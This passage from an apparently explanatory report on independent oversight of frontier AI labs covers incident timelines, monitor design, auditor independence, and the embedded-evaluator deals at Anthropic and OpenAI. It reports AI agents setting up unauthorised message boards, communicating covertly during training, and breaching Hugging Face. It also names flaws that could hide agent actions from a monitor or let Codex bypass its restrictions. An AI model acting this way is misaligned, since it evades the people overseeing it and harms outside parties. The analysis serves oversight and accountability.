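| Hugging Face | Same event, 11 July | Hugging Face tells the public, 16 July | 5 days |
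| Hugging Face | Same event, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
| Hugging Face | Same event, 11 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | Same event, 11 July | OpenAI tells the public, 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest case, April | Anthropic tells the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | Incident, 18 June | Government learns of it, 10 September | 84 days |

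These delays measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Eight days passed before OpenAI's security tool raised the alert that led the company to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI told the public only two days later. The Medicare dates do not show how much of the 84 days was spent noticing the incident and how much was spent deciding whom to tell. That distinction matters for fixing the problem, and it may matter legally where a reporting deadline runs from discovery.

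Hugging Face probably shortened the delay, because it had already announced the attack and its records helped OpenAI make the connection. A victim with a weaker security team might not have noticed the attack. An attack confined to a developer's own systems has no outside victim, so the public would depend on the developer to find it and admit it.

Outside testers can also find incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour in its own cybersecurity testing, covering 122 test runs in July. Wijk and colleagues link to it when they note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. The behaviour therefore does not seem peculiar to one OpenAI model.

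Like companies' threat reports, these cases include only what somebody found and disclosed, so they cannot show how often monitoring fails. Companies also do not publish the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The count of incidents depends on how hard they look, and a company that never searched its old runs would have fewer to report. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of old runs and found that agents had sometimes communicated through unauthorised channels during training. In one training run, the overall rate of such communication stayed fairly flat while the more serious kind rose sharply.

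### What the companies changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since tightened its sandboxes and reduced their internet access. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and evaluation of frontier models, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. Anthropic widened its offline monitoring in August. Both companies later pledged to let outside evaluators work within their organizations.

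OpenAI's most useful change may be requiring staff to justify letting a flagged activity continue. The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders knew roughly what the agents were doing and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to do so. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and is specifying who can order a shutdown.

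OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had been using the new message board since 8 July. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, and checking the claim was outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for the monitor.

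A run can also continue for hours after staff are paged and begin reviewing it, as one did in the OpenAI episode described earlier. In a fairer test, outsiders would mix the July transcripts with ordinary ones from the same weeks and feed them to the monitor in order. They could record when the first alert came, how many false alarms came with it, and how long the staff on duty took to stop the run.

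## What makes a monitor independent

A monitor can be independent in some ways but not others. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack were financially independent of OpenAI, but the company still had some control over what they could examine and publish.

### Seven parts to check

| Part | What to ask | What a company can do if it controls this |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the monitor? | Pick a lenient one |
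| Payment | Who pays, and does the money depend on the findings or on repeat business? | Reward a mild report |
| Scope | Who decides what the monitor examines? | Leave out the weakest area |
| Access | Who decides which records, staff and time the monitor gets? | Starve an inquiry without refusing it |
| Publication | Who can delay, cut or block the report? | Bury a finding |
| Ending | Who can stop the work, and for what reasons? | Threaten not to renew |
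| Next job | Where may the monitor's staff work afterwards? | Offer them a career |

The 2023 ASPIRE framework covered the first five. The last two matter more now that some evaluators stay inside a company for months. A contract can settle most of these questions in advance, but it takes years to see where a monitor's staff go on to work.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had little control over its access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before release. SecureBio cut the scope of its tests to fit, and then got four days. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days'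 notice before a public release.

A company's control over publication can vary among its evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how these arrangements affect a monitor's honesty comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions on three visits and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of hiring and paying these auditors.

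The plants chose and paid their auditors, although the existing rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had a different system:

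- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not dismiss the auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

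The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges secretly repeated some of the readings there too. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

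The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. This figure is less reliable than the one for false reporting because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The researchers point out that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far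 above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, and audit firms that had recently had a backcheck at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at such plants. Under the old system, limits on repeat business and a threat of decertification did not keep auditors honest while the plants hired and paid them.

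### What could work with few evaluators

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since it works as well with three evaluators as with 40. However, it would remove less of the pressure on an AI evaluator than it did in Gujarat, because an AI evaluator needs unreleased models and large amounts of computing as well as money. METR has disclosed that its access to models and computing gives it a reason to keep relations with the companies cordial, NPR reports. If a central fund paid METR but each developer still decided whether to grant it access, developers would keep much of their influence, so the assignment would have to include a right of access.

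Random assignment is harder to apply to AI because there are few evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they offered to do more audits under the new system than there were plants. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Far fewer could test a company's internal monitoring. If only three could, and one had a conflict of interest, choosing randomly between the other two would add little. But much of the benefit of random assignment may have come from taking the choice away from the plant. A public body could choose AI evaluators on merit and appoint them for a fixed term that the developer could not cut short.

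Backchecks would need some redesign for AI. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a backcheck, had an 89% chance that at least one would be checked. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports only five times so far, so checking 20% of the reviews would mean checking one. Checking individual claims within the reviews would be better. For example, a second team could recount how many transcripts the company's monitor covered or reread a sample of the flags that staff dismissed. The colleges that did the backchecks in Gujarat never audited the plants in the study themselves, so they were not competing for the work they checked. Universities or government institutes could play the same role for AI.

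Linking pay to accuracy looks much less promising, because no instrument can check whether a risk is "very low" in the way a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later. If pay depended on agreement with a second team, evaluators would have a reason to guess what that team would say. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company's board could do this by planting a few invented incidents in the logs that an evaluator searches. This would test skill as well as honesty, and the evaluator would have to agree to it beforehand.

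Plant owners in Gujarat had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten plants in the year before the study. Better reports about an AI company will have less effect if nobody can penalize the company for what they reveal.

### Financial auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

The auditors in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a monitor works beside a company's staff for months and gradually adopts their point of view. Critics call this gradual shift capture.

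Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that embedded evaluators will go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, make friends and find it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These are informed opinions, but nobody has had time to measure the effect, because the first standing arrangement of this kind at an AI company is about two months old.

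Regulators in other industries accept the risk of having inspectors work close to the staff they oversee. Charnock and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, and that a federal bank regulator has examiners permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors and examiners work for public agencies, and the plant or bank cannot remove them. An evaluator who enters an AI company at its invitation is just as close to the staff but does not have that protection.

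Financial auditors are more like the auditors in Gujarat, because they usually work for private firms that their clients choose and pay. American rules require these firms to describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Rules in nuclear power, banking and auditing also make people rotate between assignments or wait out a cooling-off period before taking a job with a company they have examined.

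A cooling-off period makes it less tempting for evaluators to please a future employer, rotation limits familiarity, and disclosure lets readers judge a conflict for themselves. All three have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that rotation loses knowledge of the company's systems and that cooling-off periods make recruitment harder. They suggest that people from the evaluator's organisation who do not work at the developer should periodically review the findings. This should reduce the influence of friendships with the developer's staff, but the organisation would still have a reason to please the developer because it needs to be invited back.

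Research on finance offers more evidence about the influence of money than about the influence of friendship. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose. Duflo and colleagues' own results also suggest that the right incentives can overcome a cosy relationship, at least for auditors who visit only briefly.

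Unannounced visits are common in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. They help because a scheduled visit gives a company time to prepare. In Gujarat, auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day. Charnock and colleagues warn that surprise visits to an AI company would be difficult to organise, because evaluators need vetting and company devices first. An embedded evaluator already has both, so she could check the previous day's flags without notice. However, working inside the company also makes capture more likely.

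### Internal audit

Internal auditors are part of the company but separate from the teams they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who report directly to the board and have unrestricted access to internal information, at least in principle. The chief auditor proposes a work plan and the board approves it, so managers cannot simply remove their own departments from the plan.

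An auditor might sample 200 severe flags and find that 40 waited more than a week for review, although company policy requires review within one day. If the auditor reported to the head of safety, who is responsible for the delay, the finding might go no further. If the auditor reported directly to the board, the board would hear about the delay whether or not the head of safety agreed.

But if the board had approved the delay to keep a product launch on schedule, the auditor would have no one higher in the company to tell, and the public would not normally see the report. Reporting to the board therefore protects the auditor from managers but not from the company as a whole. Even that protection may be weak in a company whose founder dominates the board. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Jonas Schuett that genuine independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led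 companies.

A company can also hire outsiders to do some or all of this work. Gomez and colleagues think full outsourcing raises fewer concerns about independence but more about security, and they favour an internal chief auditor working with outside specialists. The auditors would still serve the board, so they would not be public monitors.

Internal audit is nevertheless well suited to some of the failures of 2026, such as warnings that never reached the right people. Auditors in other industries already know how to check logging, access controls and incident response. These controls also change more slowly than AI models, so audit results stay valid for longer. An outside evaluator would benefit from reading the internal auditors' reports, which should show where problems recur.

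### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio follows. AEF-1 includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest.

The first condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), is that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce possible conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on what they find. Companies should also admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. The letter asks evaluators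 to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms of work.

The Forum's ban on other significant business is demanding. In mid-September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, according to NPR, which is hard to reconcile with the ban. However, the first condition does not specify who should choose the evaluator, and it sets no cooling-off period.

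Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues that its AEF-1 rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and are too lenient about family and friends (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026). He invents a founder who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating it, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

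The example is a caricature, but its point about job offers is good. A form that evaluators complete before they start cannot include an offer they receive halfway through. A rule could require evaluators to report offers as they arrive, and a cooling-off period would make an offer less valuable. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of future access. No disclosure form could prevent that, which is another reason for someone other than the developer to decide who gets access.

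Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), lists links between the Forum's members. One METR board member, for instance, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Such links make it less likely that two member organisations would count as fully independent checks on each other, though they are to be expected in a small field and do not show that anyone changed a finding. The Forum's members would also gain work and influence if every company had to embed evaluators.

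AEF-1 has still been useful. The public learned about the four-day test from SecureBio's disclosure under the standard, although the disclosure did not get SecureBio more time.

### Who should pay

If the developer pays the evaluator directly, the two are in much the same position as the plants and auditors in Gujarat. Agreeing on a flat fee in advance removes the most obvious problem, but the evaluator still has reason to hope for another contract.

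METR relies on donors and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over about six months to September 2026. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers. More donations alone are therefore unlikely to solve the shortage of evaluators.

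Donors may have interests of their own. The writer Kevin Bass alleges that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund philanthropic bodies that support METR. Protos says it has not verified the allegation. Moskovitz says his shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the bodies Bass names, says it did not receive the shares.

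Even if Bass were right about the money, that would not show that METR had softened its reviews. METR publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence in May and reported in November that the company's progress had sped up sharply, and neither seems intended to please a donor. But readers should not have to infer independence from a few critical findings. Evaluators could ask their large donors to disclose any stakes in AI companies, then publish the answers. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, also sensibly proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder.

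Another option is a shared fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common pool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding. An evaluator paid from the pool would no longer depend on the company it was examining. But if the industry also decided who received grants, evaluators would still have to keep it happy. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool and assigned the auditors, and the plants controlled neither. A levy on AI companies could work similarly if it were compulsory, so that no company could stop paying after a bad review, and if somebody outside the industry allocated the money.

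Governments could also fund evaluations from general taxation, as Britain and the United States already do for their testing institutes. Unlike other funders, a government can require access by law. But a government that buys a company's models, or wants its own country's developers to stay ahead, has reasons to prefer a mild report. Funding from several sources would limit each funder's influence, unless they all wanted the same result.

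### The cost of strict separation

The strictest rule would bar anyone with past ties to a frontier developer. It would have excluded Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Chiodo, despite his worries about capture, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Charnock and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban would be impractical and undesirable, and they put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

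An evaluator's expertise can outweigh her loyalty to the company. Suppose a company's monitoring has 100 serious flaws. An evaluator with no ties to the industry finds 20 and publishes them all. A former employee finds 60 but withholds a third of them out of loyalty. She still publishes 40, and would publish fewer than the outsider only if she withheld more than two-thirds of her findings.

The comparison is less favourable if she leaves out the worst flaws, and readers of her report would have no way to know. Rather than exclude her, the evaluator's organisation could let her investigate and have a colleague with no ties to the company read all her notes and decide what goes into the report. The colleague would need enough access to follow the evidence, but would not need to have found it.

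## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, whatever its competitors did. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes this as the first step in his plan to slow improvement in AI models. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outsiders would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but Anthropic had given one evaluator much broader access than OpenAI had given any of its four.

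### GovAI's case for a continuous presence

Later in September, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, set out what such arrangements could achieve. Evaluators working on site can examine live systems, ask an engineer what an odd log entry means, and follow up a surprising result without negotiating for each document. They can handle sensitive material under physical controls, which is safer than sending it to their own offices. They may also find weaknesses before an agent exploits them. If an incident happens, they already have a contract and know the systems, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to agree terms with OpenAI afterwards.

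The paper also lists three drawbacks. Evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They may uncover something that embarrasses the company or exposes it to lawsuits, and they take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and using template contracts. These measures should help with secrets and staff time, but legal exposure is harder to manage. A company that is being sued has reason to worry about what outsiders write down, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents in the same week that the company announced its assessors.

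The paper then works through seven design questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
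| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after incidents, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra work after serious incidents or major changes |
| What must the contract settle? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All of these, in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
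| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; in time, a government body |

Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators get any further information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. The developer would have to tell them the reason.

A pilot at OpenAI illustrates the case for keeping evaluators inside a company for longer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a potential way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its restrictions and act with its user's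 full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their findings applied to the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Evaluators who stayed could have tested the fixes and the expanded system, although a longer stay increases the risk of evaluators losing their independence from the company.

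### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is the closest to what GovAI proposed. Clubic reports that Anthropic gives the six METR employees the access described earlier and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The evaluators can report on the level of risk, incidents and the company's practices, so they can examine both a problem in the model and how the people responsible handled it.

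It is understandable that Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from them, but each exclusion creates a blind spot.

Without customer data, the METR team can probably examine the classifiers that detect misuse, but cannot read the conversations to see what they missed. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, so a company that asks its lawyers to lead an incident investigation may be able to withhold much of what the lawyers write, including the parts an evaluator most needs.

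Architecture matters to evaluators partly because monitors depend heavily on models' written reasoning. A new design might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, and an evaluator would want to know that before trusting the monitor. Anthropic is concerned that METR's staff may also work for other developers and could leak the design. It says it will generally try to share architectural details when they are important enough, after internal approval.

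The METR team's work inside Anthropic is also closed to the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, which is especially important because METR is also assessing OpenAI. But it hinders one safeguard against capture, which is a periodic review of the team's findings by METR colleagues who work elsewhere. They could not do this properly without seeing the evidence. Anthropic could solve the problem by giving access to one or two METR reviewers who are not based at the company.

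METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations with whatever access the company chooses to give. Those in the middle tier see more and have greater freedom to publish. Newer partners start with less access while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources they need. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards.

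Starting evaluators with limited access is sensible for security, but it also lets the company reward the evaluators it likes. An evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier has much the same reason to be lenient as one hoping for a new contract. Publishing the criteria for promotion would reduce that pressure.

### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, four weeks before the METR arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, including by attacking them, and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity.

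Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Clubic points out that paying Accenture directly is in tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators should not depend on it financially.

Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses may be a bigger problem than the fee. A finding that Claude was unsafe for some commercial use could cost Accenture sales as well as annoy its client. Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, partly agrees but would expect less neutrality from an evaluator so invested in selling the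 product. The commentator also thinks Anthropic chose Accenture for its size, since a small nonprofit cannot supply as many people.

That is a real advantage, because an investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, while METR struggles to hire even with its recent donations. Accenture could reasonably do work that needs many people and produces results others can check, such as attacking safeguards. Anthropic should have other evaluators make any judgement that could delay a product Accenture sells.

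### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Each has its own task and terms.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. It will examine four questions:

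- whether training rewards subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it

In an announcement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promises to give the team access to selected models and training checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), as well as training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour.

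METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a wider review of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it would cover.

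Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests rather than the models themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site starting in early December, with access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many old transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

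Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace. The two organizations intend to follow it with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. That assessment would also cover how test results influence decisions to release a model, which would be valuable because even a good test protects nobody if managers ignore the result.

Goodfire will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to strengthening the company's own monitoring than to adding an outside check.

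### The terms side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR in the top tier; SecureBio in the lowest; Accenture's work still taking shape | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI approves each person from Transluce |
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce, with a follow-up planned |
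| Access | METR: close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and documents for each task |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Apollo Research can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Scope | METR: risks, incidents and company practices | Alignment, alignment tests and one large training run; a review of monitoring not yet settled |
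| Money | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |

OpenAI has more outside organisations than Anthropic, and they bring different skills. But if OpenAI chooses the records each assessor sees, all of them may miss a problem that appears only in the records it left out. METR's team at Anthropic is more likely to find a problem that nobody thought to show it, although Anthropic has no second organisation with comparable access to catch what METR misses.

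### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics said almost immediately that OpenAI's terms fell short of the access Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack.

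Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, pointing out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Intellectual property could cover almost anything at a company whose main asset is its research. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article.

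OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for judging its safety claims.

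Both sides have a point, but the critics are right about the promise. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to disparage it, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, called for access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with narrower terms.

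The missing Slack access could be an important gap, because much of the failure before the Hugging Face attack lay in how OpenAI's staff handled warnings. An assessor could learn from the transcripts how the agents behaved, but would need the messages staff sent each other to find out why nobody stopped them. None of the tasks OpenAI has agreed to so far focuses mainly on how its staff respond to alerts, and thezvi makes the broader complaint that none checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

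A narrow assessment can still be useful, since a careful search of OpenAI's largest training run could find serious misbehaviour that the company had missed. No law required OpenAI to allow the search. thezvi welcomes the programme as a first step but insists that it does not fulfil the pledge. The follow-up with Transluce and the larger monitoring review with METR are obvious opportunities for OpenAI to show that it intends to go further.

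### What six people can cover

Anthropic's arrangement has also drawn criticism, mainly because the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic defends embedded evaluation by comparing it to placing examiners inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow processes developed over decades. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading.

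How serious this is depends on what the six try to do. Suppose they spend half their working time, about 120 hours a week in total, rereading flags from Anthropic's monitor. At five minutes per flag, they could read 1,440 a week. That is only about 1.4% of the 100,000 flags the monitor produces, but nearly 30 times as many as Anthropic's own staff read. If the evaluators chose flags at random and found that the company had wrongly dismissed 5% of them, the true rate for all flags would probably be between 4% and 6%. Six people could therefore measure how well one part of the system works, even though they would miss most individual errors.

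While the evaluators read flags, nobody is testing the security controls or asking whether a new training method rewards deception. Krell warns that two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach, but that any assurance they give about the rest is guesswork. The METR team can avoid giving false assurance by listing the areas it did not examine alongside its findings in each report. Krell also suggests watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable, which seems a fair test, provided METR can find the people.

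### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who gives secrets to outsiders, even well-meaning ones, and how serious this case was depends on what the researchers shared and with whom.

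The researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he said nobody had a good answer. This is one side's account, but it fits the terms that OpenAI announced.

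Whichever account is fairer, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. So an engineer with a concern about her manager would have to let the company know that she wanted to talk. She might well say nothing, knowing that colleagues had lost their jobs over information they shared in outside safety work.

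An approved list can also leave out everyone who knows about a problem, even if no one intends it to. Suppose 200 people work in the relevant teams, ten of them know about a failure, and OpenAI approves 20. If it picked the 20 at random, the chance that at least one of them knew would be about two in three. If it picked only senior people who could explain the system well, and the ten were all junior staff on one team, the chance would be zero.

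OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control these conversations, because most employees do not know which secrets an assessor is cleared to hear. It also has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Apollo Research can publish something it heard from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

A safer approach would be to tell all staff in writing what they can discuss with assessors without permission, and to promise not to punish them for doing so. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported. Anthropic's encouragement to its employees is a better start than an approved list, but encouragement alone does not protect them, and nobody yet knows how freely staff will talk.

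### First findings

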